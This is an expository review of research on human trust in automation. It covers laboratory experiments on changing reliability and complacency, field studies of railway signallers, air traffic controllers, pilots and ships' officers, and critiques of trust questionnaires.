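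Long experience with a machine can become a disadvantage if the machine changes. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the main colour in a display over 300 trials, with automated recommendations whose reliability changed. Trust started high and declined when reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent, but it also declined when reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent. In a second experiment, where reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent, trust increased.

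Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to restore once people have used an unreliable system, and they recommend introducing automation only when it is reliable enough. People may also have given too much weight to old evidence. If reliability rose steadily from 50 to 100 per cent, the advice was right in about 75 per cent of all trials, and if it rose from 70 to 100 per cent, in about 85 per cent. Someone who began by expecting 80 per cent and gave every trial equal weight would end up trusting the first system less than at the start and the second one more, as the participants did. She would be wrong about the first system despite weighing all the evidence, because by then it was making no mistakes. A person who expects a machine to change should give more weight to its recent performance.

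Rittenberg and colleagues also found that reliability affected trust more when people were more confident in their own ability to do the task. This may be because people who can see the right colour for themselves can tell when the advice is wrong.

### Why these experiments seldom catch an assumption

All these experiments follow people as they form and revise opinions of a machine, so they are well suited to studying trust like Ruth's, but they give participants little chance to develop trust like Martin's. Jieun Lee's drivers finished in about 40 minutes, and Lee and Moray's participants met their first fault within three days of starting. Jieun Lee also told her students, before the main part of her first replication, that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some versions of the plant. Someone who has just heard this can hardly take the pump for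 granted.

The ratings could have a similar effect. Marking a line after every run to show how far she trusts the pump makes a person think about whether she trusts it, whereas no one has asked Martin about his trust in seven months.

The three students who never left automatic mode in Jieun Lee's first replication may have come closest to Martin's attitude. Or they may have compared the two modes during training and sensibly decided that the controller was better at the job than they were. We can't tell which from their trust ratings or the log of their settings. A researcher could find out by letting the plant run without a fault for several weeks, asking nothing about trust, and recording how often people looked at the main vat before the pump first went wrong.

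## Experiments on what operators expect and how often they check

People can arrive at a laboratory already assuming that a machine will work, so experimenters do not always have to wait weeks for trust like Martin's to develop. Some researchers have asked participants what they expect of automation before they use it, or changed those expectations by describing the machine differently. Others have studied how closely people watch a machine that seems to be working.

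### Expecting perfection

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students decided, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

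Psychologists attribute this pattern to a "perfect automation schema", a set of preconceptions about automation. People with this schema expect automation to work almost flawlessly and are unforgiving when it does not. An aid that is right nine times out of ten might disappoint them, though it might impress someone who expected only seven.

In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) wrote a questionnaire with separate scales for two parts of the schema, high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking (roughly, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is no good). In two studies, participants answered the questionnaire, used imperfect aids and reported their trust. All-or-none thinkers lost more trust after the aid made errors, but people with high expectations did not. The two scales were only weakly related,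 so Huber and colleagues suggest treating them as separate traits, with all-or-none thinking as the better measure of the schema.

High expectations seem to affect how much people trust a machine while it is working. Three other studies linked high expectations to greater trust but found no such link for all-or-none thinking. One of them involved F-16 pilots whose aircraft can automatically avoid hitting the ground. In a baggage-screening experiment with 225 people, those who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more to changes in an aid's reliability, so someone can expect a lot of a machine and still pay attention to how well it works.

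Neither scale directly measures trust as assumption. A person's high expectations may be a judgement based on the many good machines she has used. All-or-none thinking resembles the reasoning of the man who allowed for only an excellent controller or a badly wired one. He was still weighing evidence, even though one early failure reversed his opinion. Someone who deflects questions about a machine, as Nguyen describes, might lose no trust after an error, so a researcher looking for large losses of trust would overlook him.

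Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, reported that answers to the original perfect automation schema questionnaire did not agree well with one another, and wrote a new version. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, note that recent evidence contradicts earlier support for the schema. A student who loses faith in an aid after an error might also lose faith in a human adviser who makes one after being introduced as an expert. If so, the schema would not be specific to automation.

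### The effect of calling an aid an expert

A description alone can change how readily people follow a machine. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss asked 41 students to find a target in simulated radar images that each appeared for one second. In most trials an aid then displayed a 25, 50 or 75 per cent confidence that a target was present. Some students read that the aid was highly advanced and had superior test scores, while others read that it was obsolete and had inferior ones. The displayed confidence was accurate for both groups. For example, 18 of the 24 images rated at 75 per cent contained a target.

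With clear images, the description made no significant difference. With poor images, it did when the aid was at least 50 per cent confident:

| Aid's confidence | Images with a target, out of 24 | Targets reported with the "advanced" aid | Targets reported with the "obsolete" aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 9.0 | 10.1 (no significant difference) |
| 50% | 12 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| 75% | 18 | 20.3 | 17.8 |

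The strangest result is in the middle row, where the aid's confidence rating was 50 per cent. That rating means the chances of a target are even, whether the aid is advanced or obsolete, yet the students who thought it was advanced reported more targets. They also reported a target in 68 per cent of the poor images that contained none, compared with 58 per cent for the other group.

A careful judge would use test scores as evidence, but these students gave the description the most weight when they could not see the image well enough to check the advice. An operator who can look at the basin needs to depend less on the maker's reputation than one who has only a number on a screen.

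The results for the clear images also show why researchers should not measure calibration only by totals. When the aid's confidence was 75 per cent, students reported an average of 18.4 targets, almost exactly the right number. Yet they reported a target in 63 per cent of the images that had none, compared with 36 per cent without advice. They followed the aid about as often as was appropriate, but often on the wrong images.

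### Telling drivers about a car's limits

Psychologists in Germany ran two driving-simulator experiments to test the effect of explaining a machine's weaknesses in advance. The simulated car could drive and overtake by itself on a motorway while the participant played a game on a tablet. The researchers repeatedly paused the drive and asked participants to rate several statements about their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

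In the first experiment, 31 people drove a car that twice prompted them to take over because it had reached a limit of what it could handle. Halfway through, the car also malfunctioned for 16 of them. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Everyone had seen a similar stop during practice, without being told why it happened.

The second experiment had 47 people in four groups, and the car no longer asked them to take over. It malfunctioned for two of the groups. Beforehand, the researchers told one of these two groups that large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could reflect light and confuse the sensors. They also described the safe stop to this group in detail and let its members experience one in practice. The other group knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

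| Event | Participants | Average trust before | Just after | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request to take over, experiment 1 | 31 | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, experiment 1 | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction without an explanation, experiment 2 | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction with an explanation beforehand, experiment 2 | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The drivers' trust fell briefly after the first request to take back control. It fell again after the second and had not recovered by the last measurement. A car that hands back control at the edge of its design conditions is performing as designed, so someone who trusted it purely because of its specification would have no reason to trust it less. The drivers may have been judging how useful the car was, and a car that repeatedly hands back control is less useful even if it does so at the right time.

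The malfunction had a larger effect than the first request, but trust recovered after both. By the end of the automated drive, drivers who had experienced a malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who had not. But the simulated stop was mild, and nobody could be hurt. Part of the drop in trust may have come from the questionnaire, which was longer just after the malfunction than just before it. In the first experiment, trust fell slightly at that point, from 5.33 to 5.22, even among drivers whose car had not malfunctioned.

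Trust fell by 0.47 points in the group without an explanation and by 0.08 in the group with one. The researchers concluded that explaining malfunctions beforehand prevents the fall, because the fall was statistically significant in only one group. That does not show that the groups differed from each other, and with 11 and 12 people the difference could easily be chance. The explanation also came with a practice stop, but the practice alone is unlikely to have made the difference, since everyone in the first experiment had practised a stop without an explanation and their trust still fell by 0.63.

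Telling people about the car's weaknesses did not noticeably lower their trust in it. Before the main drive, the 23 people who had heard the explanation rated their trust at 5.19 and the other 24 rated it at 5.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence that an honest manual would not deter users, although the participants were in a simulator and had already agreed to use the car.

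### A judgement or another assumption

Drivers whose trust survives a malfunction may have understood the car's limits, or they may have replaced one assumption with another. A driver who had assumed that the car does not malfunction might, after hearing the explanation, assume that any malfunction comes from reflected light and ends in a safe stop. His trust would be as steady as that of a driver who had started to look out for white lorries.

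A different malfunction could show whether drivers were using the explanation to judge the car or had only changed their assumption about it. Suppose the car stops under a grey sky with no other vehicle in sight. A driver who was judging the car would notice that the explanation does not fit and trust the car less, whereas one who had only changed his assumption would blame the sensors again. The German researchers did not include such a case or record whether drivers watched the road more closely near lorries.

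Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who knew why an automated aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. A student who has heard a reason for the mistakes can excuse each one without keeping track of how many there are.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an aid did not point it out, or take a wrong action because an aid recommended it. The review concludes that both novices and experts show this bias, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This unqualified conclusion is hard to reconcile with evidence that people use aids better when they know the conditions in which errors are likely, although instructions could help without removing the bias entirely.

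An explanation's effect on an operator may depend on whether it tells her what to check. If the makers tell Ruth only that level sensors sometimes stick, she can use this to excuse a wrong reading afterwards, but it gives her little to base a judgement on. If they tell her that this type of sensor sticks on damp nights and then shows a constant number, she knows when to look at the gauge on the basin wall and what would indicate a fault.

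### Missed failures

Operators who assume that a machine will work should be slow to notice when it stops working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this with a flight simulation. Participants steered the aircraft and managed its fuel by hand, while automation detected and corrected engine faults. The automation missed some faults, which participants had to catch themselves. They caught fewer of these when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low.

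When watching for faults was the participants' only task, they detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of changes in reliability, so their difficulty came from having to divide their attention. Parasuraman and colleagues described the results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency induced by automation affects performance.

One explanation is that variable reliability kept reminding people that the automation could get worse. An operator whose controller handles every rainfall the same way gets no such reminders. If so, consistency, which Muir made the first basis of trust, can also lead people to stop checking.

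Other evidence is more mixed. In one experiment, a computer detected possible conflicts between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task but occasionally failed. The researchers expected people with the computer's help to be less alert and worse at detecting conflicts than people without it, but the results supported neither prediction. However, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

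### How often it pays to look

Neville Moray, who had run the pasteurisation experiments with Muir, did not accept that missing a failure proves complacency. In 2000, he and Toshiyuki Inagaki complained that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). They argue that an operator with several tasks does best to look only rarely at a machine that rarely fails, and will miss some failures as a result.

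A small model makes the argument exact. Suppose each look at the basin costs Ruth an amount c, because she has to neglect something else. The controller fails f times an hour on average, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs d. If she looks every T hours, a failure will wait T/2 hours on average before she sees it. The total cost per hour is

c/T + f × d × T/2

The first part falls as she looks less often, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

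T = √(2c / (f × d))

If a look costs £1, an unnoticed failure costs £100 an hour, and the controller fails once in 200 hours of rain, Ruth should look every two hours. With a better controller that fails only once in 800 hours, she should look every four hours.

If an experimenter allows one hour to notice each failure and counts the rest as missed, an operator who follows the best strategy catches half of the failures with the worse controller but only a quarter with the better one. Her detection rate has halved although she has made no mistake, so the experimenter would be wrong to call her complacent.

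To show that an operator is complacent, a researcher has to compare how often she checks the gauges with how often she should. If the best interval between checks is four hours and she checks every eight, she is complacent, even if she happens to catch every failure that month. The researcher can record each glance with an eye tracker, or hide every reading until the participant clicks on it and count the clicks. An eye tracker also records glances where the person doesn't take in what the gauge shows, while clicking makes each look slower and more deliberate than it would be at work.

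*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a comparison of this kind for a flight simulation with one automated task. The researchers assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculated which way had the lowest. They applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty than necessary.

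In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The best strategy depends on how much harm a late discovery does, so this result need not contradict the formula above. Suppose Ruth has exactly ten minutes to catch a fault before the damage is done. Checking every ten minutes catches every fault, so there is no point in checking more often. Checking every 20 minutes halves the number of checks but misses half the faults. As long as faults are common enough to make checking worthwhile at all, ten minutes is the best interval, whether the controller fails once an hour or once a day.

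Moray's objection is much weaker when the best strategy does not depend on reliability, because a person who looks less often at a more reliable machine cannot then justify this by saying that it needed less attention. The sampling model is therefore better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures, at least for that simulation. Its weakness is that the researchers decided how much each task mattered. Participants who gave steering more importance than the researchers did would, sensibly by their own standards, have looked at the automated task less often.

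Ruth and Martin might both leave the gauge alone for four hours on a single night, so even a perfect measure of how often they looked would not distinguish judging from assuming. A researcher would have to change something that matters to the decision, such as the forecast or the damage a flood would do. If the risk rose, Ruth should start to look more often, but Martin would probably carry on as before.

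### Checking the output of artificial intelligence

Developers of artificial intelligence have tried to help people decide when to check a system by showing its confidence in its answers. In two experiments, Ingram had participants work with a program that classified images and gave them different displays of its confidence. The second experiment added a map highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced the program's answer. The results on trust were inconclusive, although participants said they understood the program's decisions better with the map.

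Feeling that one understands a decision may not be a reliable sign that it is right. A map can show that the program based its answer on the dog in the picture and not on the grass, but the program may still have named the wrong breed. As with the explanations that Dzindolet and colleagues gave, a researcher would need to show that people used the map to reject wrong answers as well as to accept right ones.

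Moray's point about the time and effort that looking takes is especially relevant to language models, because checking a claim can take longer than producing it. Suppose a model gives a claim with a link to its source, and reading the source takes the user three minutes. If one claim in 50 is wrong and a mistake would set her back an hour, checking saves her 60/50, or 1.2 minutes, on average, so she is better off not checking. If a mistake would set her back ten hours, checking saves 12 minutes on average and is well worth the three.

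An experimenter therefore could not call users complacent just because they opened few sources. A better experiment would give the same people claims with low and high stakes, and record which sources they opened. Users who judge the model's reliability should check more when a mistake would be serious. Those who assume that its answers are correct would have no reason to check high-stakes claims more, so their mistakes would be no less common in the work that matters most.

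## Operators at work and what they say in questionnaires

Railway signallers, air traffic controllers, pilots and ships' officers may work with the same equipment for years, and their mistakes can kill people. Researchers have watched some of them at work and asked others what they think of their equipment.

### Signallers and Automated Route Setting

Balfe and colleagues studied signallers who supervise Automated Route Setting (ARS), a system that had run on parts of the British railway for several decades. Setting a route means arranging the points and signals so that a train can pass. ARS does this for every train in the timetable, and when trains run late it works out which should go first. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

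A signaller who expects automatic route setting (ARS) to choose badly can set the route himself first, or switch ARS off over one stretch of track. Signallers rarely switch it off altogether except in extreme disruption. They mostly work alongside the automation and step in briefly, whereas participants in laboratory studies usually have to choose between automatic and manual control.

A researcher watched each of eight workstations in four signalling centres three times, always from 4:30 to 6 p.m. The 24 sessions covered 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS. Every five seconds, the researcher noted what the signaller was doing.

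| Activity | What it included | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watching the screens and doing nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
| Intervening | Setting routes and giving other commands | 9% | 1–19% |
| Planning | Looking up timetables and delays | 11% | 3–23% |
| Communicating | Telephone calls and talk about current traffic | 8% | 0.4–21% |
| Quiet time | Chatting, reading, making tea | 22% | 4–66% |

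At one centre signallers also operated level crossings by camera, which accounts for the remaining time.

While monitoring, the signallers sometimes sat back, and in a pilot study some put their hands behind their heads, so that the observer could not tell whether they were looking at the screens. At other times they sat up and stared at one spot with a hand on the trackerball, waiting for the right moment to intervene. A signaller who does this expects ARS to go wrong at one junction in the next minute or so, and is content to leave the rest of the railway to it. In Lee and See's terms, his trust has high specificity, and it is clearly a judgement.

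Operators at the same workstation dealt with practically the same trains but spent their time very differently. Balfe and colleagues concluded that the amount of monitoring and intervention depended more on the individual than on the workstation. But one operator, whom they observed twice at the same workstation with trains running smoothly both times, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a fixed trait cannot explain that difference.

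Each of the 21 signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS at the end of one session, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Their overall trust was neutral on average, and three men strongly disagreed that they trusted ARS. Everyone agreed that it performs well in normal running, but the group strongly disagreed that it performs well when services are disrupted. Most thought it less competent than themselves. These men had relied on ARS for years without assuming that it would cope with everything.

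To relate the answers to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues compared the men at each workstation with one another and sorted them into high, medium and low groups for each activity. After leaving out repeat visits and two disrupted sessions, they had 19 men, of whom eight intervened relatively little and five relatively often. The groups differed as follows:

| Comparison | Differences in the answers |
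|---|---|
| Men who intervened little, compared with men who intervened often | More agreement that they understand how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, that it gives information on what it intends to do, that they can rely on it, that it will cope even when they have no reason to expect so, and that they trust it; less agreement that it is unpredictable |
| Men with much quiet time, compared with men with little | More agreement that ARS is easy to understand, and that it is right when they are unsure about its decision |
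| Men who monitored much, compared with men who monitored little | None |

None of the statements about competence separated the groups, although competence is what mattered most to trust in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant.

### Why understanding mattered more than competence

In the laboratory, Muir and Moray varied the pump's accuracy, so trust could change with the pump's competence. In the signalling centres, every signaller used the same system, ARS, and they largely agreed about what it could and could not do. A quality on which everyone agrees cannot explain why one signaller intervenes more than another, even if they would all switch ARS off once it began sending trains the wrong way. They agreed much less about whether they understood ARS, so understanding was more likely to distinguish those who intervened more from those who intervened less.

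Another explanation, from Balfe and colleagues, is that railways train their signallers thoroughly and keep checking their skills, which may remove the influence that competence has in a laboratory. They add that equipment on which lives depend is nearly always reliable, at least mechanically. They conclude that trust in automation at work may be fundamentally different from trust in laboratory automation. Their results don't require this conclusion, since the same psychology could produce both findings if competence varies in the laboratory and understanding varies at work.

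Understanding ARS might lead signallers to intervene less. Suppose ARS holds a local train at a red signal with a clear line ahead. A signaller who knows that ARS is making room for a late express leaves it alone, while one who does not may think it has made a mistake and send the local train on. But intervening could also limit understanding. A signaller who keeps setting routes before ARS can do so seldom finds out what it would have chosen, and so has fewer chances to learn how it works. Watching each man for an hour and a half cannot show which came first.

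The questionnaire also measured only whether signallers felt that they understood ARS. Nobody tested their understanding by giving them a late-running timetable and asking what ARS would do with it. One reason for caution is that the men who intervened little were more inclined to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not show which route it will set. They may have learned to predict its actions from other signs on the screen, or they may have liked the system and rated it more favourably on every question.

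The sample was small for so many comparisons. With 19 statements and three activities there were 57 tests, and at the usual threshold about three would show a difference by chance alone. Balfe and colleagues found nine differences, which is more than chance would normally produce. But people who agree with one favourable statement tend to agree with others, so a single accidental difference between a group of five men and a group of eight could affect several answers. All the men were experienced users of one system, and the researcher observed them only in the late afternoon, during routine weekday-like traffic with no serious emergency.

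The results do not divide the signallers neatly into those who judge and those who assume. Those who intervened little said that they understood ARS, as Ruth understands her pump. But they were also more inclined to say, like Martin, that they felt certain it would deal with a situation even if they had no reason to expect this. The same man might know well how ARS treats an ordinary late train and take the rest for granted. Or he might have meant that after years of watching ARS he expects it to manage most things, in which case he did have a reason, even though he agreed with the statement.

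### Controllers and the conflict alert

Air traffic controllers may not think of their equipment in terms of trust. In their review for EUROCONTROL, Kelly and colleagues report some evidence that controllers ask whether a tool works and stop using it if it fails badly. In interviews with four controllers about proposed tools, a typical comment was that a tool "would never be trustworthy again if it failed".

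A controller who talks like this might assume that a tool works without ever having weighed how often it fails. But he might also have a graded opinion of the tool and still make a yes-or-no decision about using it. Kelly and colleagues suggest that controllers have varying degrees of confidence in their equipment and use whatever exceeds a level that experience has taught them to require. If a controller requires eight out of ten, he will use a tool he rates at nine and one he rates at eight in the same way, and he may describe both simply as working.

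Controllers' use of an existing tool is more revealing. Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns them when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, went into service in Britain in March 1996 after long trials. The reports about it cover whether controllers find it acceptable, how to train people to use it and how to reduce nuisance alerts, which are technically correct but useless because the controller has already dealt with the problem. The reports do not contain the word "trust". Controllers came to rely on the system even though they knew it had faults.

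Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limits and can see its benefits. If so, controllers who rely on the conflict alert have judged that it is reliable. They have not assumed that it performs as designed, because they know some of the ways in which it doesn't.

The alert is also an easy case because it adds a warning while the controller still watches the radar. A nuisance alert takes a moment's attention, and a missed conflict leaves the controller no worse off than without the system, provided he has kept watching. Kelly and colleagues describe a small simulation in which an aid that failed to warn of a conflict lost more trust than one that gave a false alarm. Controllers may therefore tolerate an alert's faults mainly because most of them are nuisance alerts rather than missed conflicts.

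Controllers were less tolerant of a planning tool in another simulation. It could lead the planning controller to route one aircraft safely up through the path of another. The colleague handling the two aircraft did not trust such plans and watched them closely, expecting the aircraft to come too near each other. The plans might well have been sound, but that colleague would have been responsible if they were not. The trial did not show the expected gains in how much traffic controllers could handle, and one reason given was that they mistrusted the tools' reliability and accuracy.

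Managers can misjudge what controllers think of new technology. In a Dutch survey cited by Kelly and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of controllers disagreed with the statement that they did not trust new technology, while their managers tended to expect distrust. However, people may be more positive about technology in general than about the particular tool they are given.

### Pilots, ships' officers and the power to switch off

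A controller can ignore an alert, but some automation has to act without waiting for a person. When a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System briefly takes control and corrects the flight path. Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* explains that the pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn. He would then be unable to supervise the system when he most needs it.

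Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on, among other things, an algorithm that did not interfere when there was no danger, an escape manoeuvre like the one a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated and verified the system's reliability. The study ran from 2012 to 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, and the system entered service in September 2014.

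These are mostly grounds for judging that the system is reliable, and test pilots are unusually well placed to make that judgement. In a paper on the same case study, Ho, Skoog and colleagues note that the pilots had been involved in the system's research and development. They could know what it was supposed to do and how it had behaved when someone deliberately flew it at the ground. A squadron pilot who is given the finished system has neither advantage and depends on training to learn these things.

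If the system never interferes in 500 hours of normal flight, the pilot learns that it gives few false alarms, but almost nothing about whether it will pull up in time when he is unconscious. Similarly, the Patriot system's success in intercepting missiles did not show how it would treat friendly aircraft. A pilot who comes to like the system because it never bothers him may feel that he has judged its reliability, though he has evidence about only one of the two ways it could fail.

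A survey of ships' officers shows how much it matters to people that they can switch a machine off. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology asked 1,789 Norwegian and 227 international bridge officers about automation, in what was probably the largest international survey of its kind. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* reports that the officers trusted their autopilots greatly but did not believe that autonomous ships would make shipping safer. Industrial Distribution's *Seafarers Have Strong Doubts About the Safety of Autonomous Ships* says their views differ because officers stay in control of an autopilot and can turn it on and off as they see fit.

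An officer who trusts an autopilot for this reason is partly trusting himself to notice in time if it goes off course, so he need not believe that it never will. Avizienis and colleagues would measure his trust by how little provision he makes for the autopilot's failures. His trust is limited by that measure, because he is standing next to the switch. He would have to trust the equipment much more to feel equally safe on a ferry that steers itself.

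Officers with greater professional pride and commitment had less confidence that automation would improve safety. Pride may go with skill, and John Lee and Moray found that people with more confidence in their own ability tended to prefer manual control. But distrust can also be an assumption. An officer who takes it for granted that no machine could do his job has weighed as little evidence as Martin did in reaching the opposite conclusion. Few of these officers can have had much experience of autonomous ships, so strong opinions for or against them must have come largely from other sources.

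In a later study, Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik sorted written comments from a survey of 1,009 Norwegian officers into 12 topics. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) gives examples, some of them far more specific than a general dislike of machines. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of more than four metres unless it took the bad-weather route that he and his colleagues use. Another wanted competent outsiders to look critically at what the companies proposed. The first was asking about design conditions, and the second was asking who had checked the specification. Both were trying to judge whether the ships are reliable, so an owner who could answer their questions might change their minds, whereas an advertisement about safety probably would not.

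### What merged code shows about trust

Programmers who supervise AI systems leave a fuller record of their decisions than signallers do. When an AI system proposes a change to a program, a programmer can merge it (accept it into the shared code) or reject it. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert (undo) it. A high merge rate is not necessarily a sign of trust, and a low revert rate does not necessarily show that the trust was justified.

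Whether operators use a tool is not a safe guide to whether they trust it. Kelly and colleagues warn that a controller may have a tool open and ignore it, or leave a good tool closed because he thinks he can do better. Likewise, a programmer may merge a change because she has read every line, because the automatic tests passed, or because 40 more changes are waiting and she has to go home. In the last case she need not trust the system, just as Ruth leaves an automatic controller she doubts on "auto" during a bad night. The programmer may also reject a good change because the team no longer wants the feature.

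Revert rates depend on how hard people look for mistakes. Suppose two teams each receive 100 proposed changes, ten of them faulty. The careful team reads them all, rejects eight of the faulty ones and merges the other 92. The two faults it missed soon cause trouble, so it reverts 2 of its 92 merged changes. The careless team merges all 100 without reading them and reverts two that break something obvious. Both teams have a revert rate of about 2 per cent, but the careless team still has eight undetected faults in its program.

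More of those faults would come to light over time, so a researcher should follow the code for months rather than a week. Even then, the two rates would describe the quality of the code better than the attitude of the programmers who accepted it. To study their attitude, the researcher could record how long they spend on each change and compare changes to a payment system with changes to the colour of a button. Programmers who judge the AI system's work should spend longer on the payment changes. Those who merge both within ten seconds either assume that the code is correct or have given up trying to keep pace, and the researcher would have to ask them which.

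### Building a questionnaire from words

Asking people about trust is difficult because their answers depend on the statements that researchers choose. The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation comes from three studies by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They objected that earlier questionnaires reflected their writers' theories, so they started from the words that ordinary speakers connect with trust.

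The researchers first collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English wrote descriptions of what trust and distrust meant to them, which supplied more words. The students also marked which words on the list had to do with trust. After dropping the irrelevant and ambiguous words, the researchers had 96.

In the second study, 120 students rated how closely each of these words was related to trust or distrust. Some rated trust in general, some trust between people and some trust in automated systems. The ratings for trust and distrust had a strong negative correlation (−0.95 for automated systems), so Jian and colleagues concluded that the two are opposite ends of one scale. The most strongly related words were also much the same for machines as for people, which gives some support to Muir's decision to borrow her theory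 from human relationships.

For the third study, Jian and colleagues kept the 30 words most strongly related to trust or distrust and asked 30 people to rate how similar the words were in each of the 435 possible pairs. A cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, produced 12 clusters for trust in machines. They wrote one statement for each cluster. Five statements are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable". People rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

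The method produced odd results. The item "The system is reliable" represents a cluster of words that includes "reliability" and "honesty" but also "friendship" and "love". "Competence", "predictability" and "faith", which are central to Muir's theory, were among the 96 words but not among the final 30. "Complacency", "overtrust" and "naive", the words on the list that come closest to describing trust without evidence, were also dropped. Keeping the words most strongly connected to trust or distrust made the questionnaire good at measuring how favourable somebody's opinion is, but it removed most of the words people might use to say how they formed that opinion.

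Students supplied and rated the words while thinking about automated systems in general, and a signaller might have chosen different ones. The 1998 report left it to later work to test whether the scores change when a real system gets worse. Several later studies have supported the questionnaire, but Kelly and colleagues thought it too emotive for controllers, because a statement that a system is "underhanded" might make them suspicious when they had not been before.

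Kelly and colleagues preferred a questionnaire by Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor, which has five statements on each of five subjects: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. The statements cover, for example, whether the system responds the same way under the same conditions, and whether the user believes its advice without being certain it is correct. Balfe and colleagues took some of their statements for signallers from this questionnaire, including the one about feeling certain without a reason. The questionnaire divides trust by what people believe about the system, not by whether they have checked.

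### Asking about performance and asking about design

Lee and See's theory might seem more promising, since Ruth's trust rests largely on performance and Martin's on purpose. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wrote 21 statements, seven each on performance, process and purpose. Some concern how the system behaves, such as whether it is reliable or gives true information. Others concern its design, such as whether the design suits the situations it was meant for, or whether the user has a clear idea of what the designers intended.

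The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. If people judged performance and design separately, their answers about each should fall into separate groups. In the first survey, 326 people who had never used a highly automated car rated what they thought of one. The statements about performance and process fell into a single group, along with the two statements about knowing the designers' intent and using the car within its limits. The only other group contained the statements about faith and about the system's good intentions towards the user.

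In a survey about another kind of automated car, which most of the participants had not used, the answers fell into the same two groups. When the same 300 people rated the navigation systems on their phones, which nearly all of them had used, the answers fell into three groups, broadly in line with Lee and See's theory. Cui and colleagues therefore made two versions of the questionnaire, one with 14 statements for people who have not yet used a system and one with 11 for people who have.

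There is a simple explanation for why people merge performance and design before use. People who have never been in an automated car can hardly know from experience whether it is reliable, so they judge this from what they have heard about its design, and their answers to the two sorts of question go together. Once they have used it, they may find that it performs better or worse than its design led them to expect. Cui and colleagues say that they cannot show why the groups differ. Because they compared different machines before and after use, the difference between cars and telephones could also be the cause. In the first survey, one group of statements accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the answers and the other for only 6 per cent, which suggests that most people had a generally good or bad opinion of the car and applied it throughout.

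One of the 21 statements, that the system will always keep to its design principles, such as protecting people and machinery, comes very close to the definition of trust as assumption. Cui and colleagues dropped it from both versions because in later surveys the answers did not belong clearly enough to any one group. That is a good reason to leave a statement out of a scale that has to measure two or three things cleanly, but as a result neither version directly measures whether people expect the system to perform as designed.

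Keeping the statement would not have solved the problem, because a person can agree with it for different reasons. The same is true of the others, as Ruth and Martin might show if they filled in the questionnaire about the pump:

| Statement (shortened) | Why Ruth might agree | Why Martin might agree |
|---|---|---|
| The system behaves reliably | It kept up with four heavy rainfalls | The manual describes it as reliable |
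| The design suits the situations it was meant for | She has compared the tested inflow with the worst forecasts | The makers must have known what the station needed |
| I understand how it works | She can say when the pump will speed up | He has read the manual |
| It always keeps to its design principles | She has seen the inspection records | It has not occurred to him that it might not |
| It will help even where I am unsure that it is meant to | The pump had speed in reserve on the worst night | The controller is there to deal with water |
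| Errors are pardonable, because the designers meant well | She knows what caused the last one | Good engineers built it, so one bad night proves nothing |

The statement about pardonable errors comes closest in these questionnaires to what Nguyen calls deflecting a question. It remained in both versions of the Chinese scale. It describes somebody who has seen a mistake and declines to draw a conclusion from it, but Ruth could also agree with it after carefully investigating the mistake.

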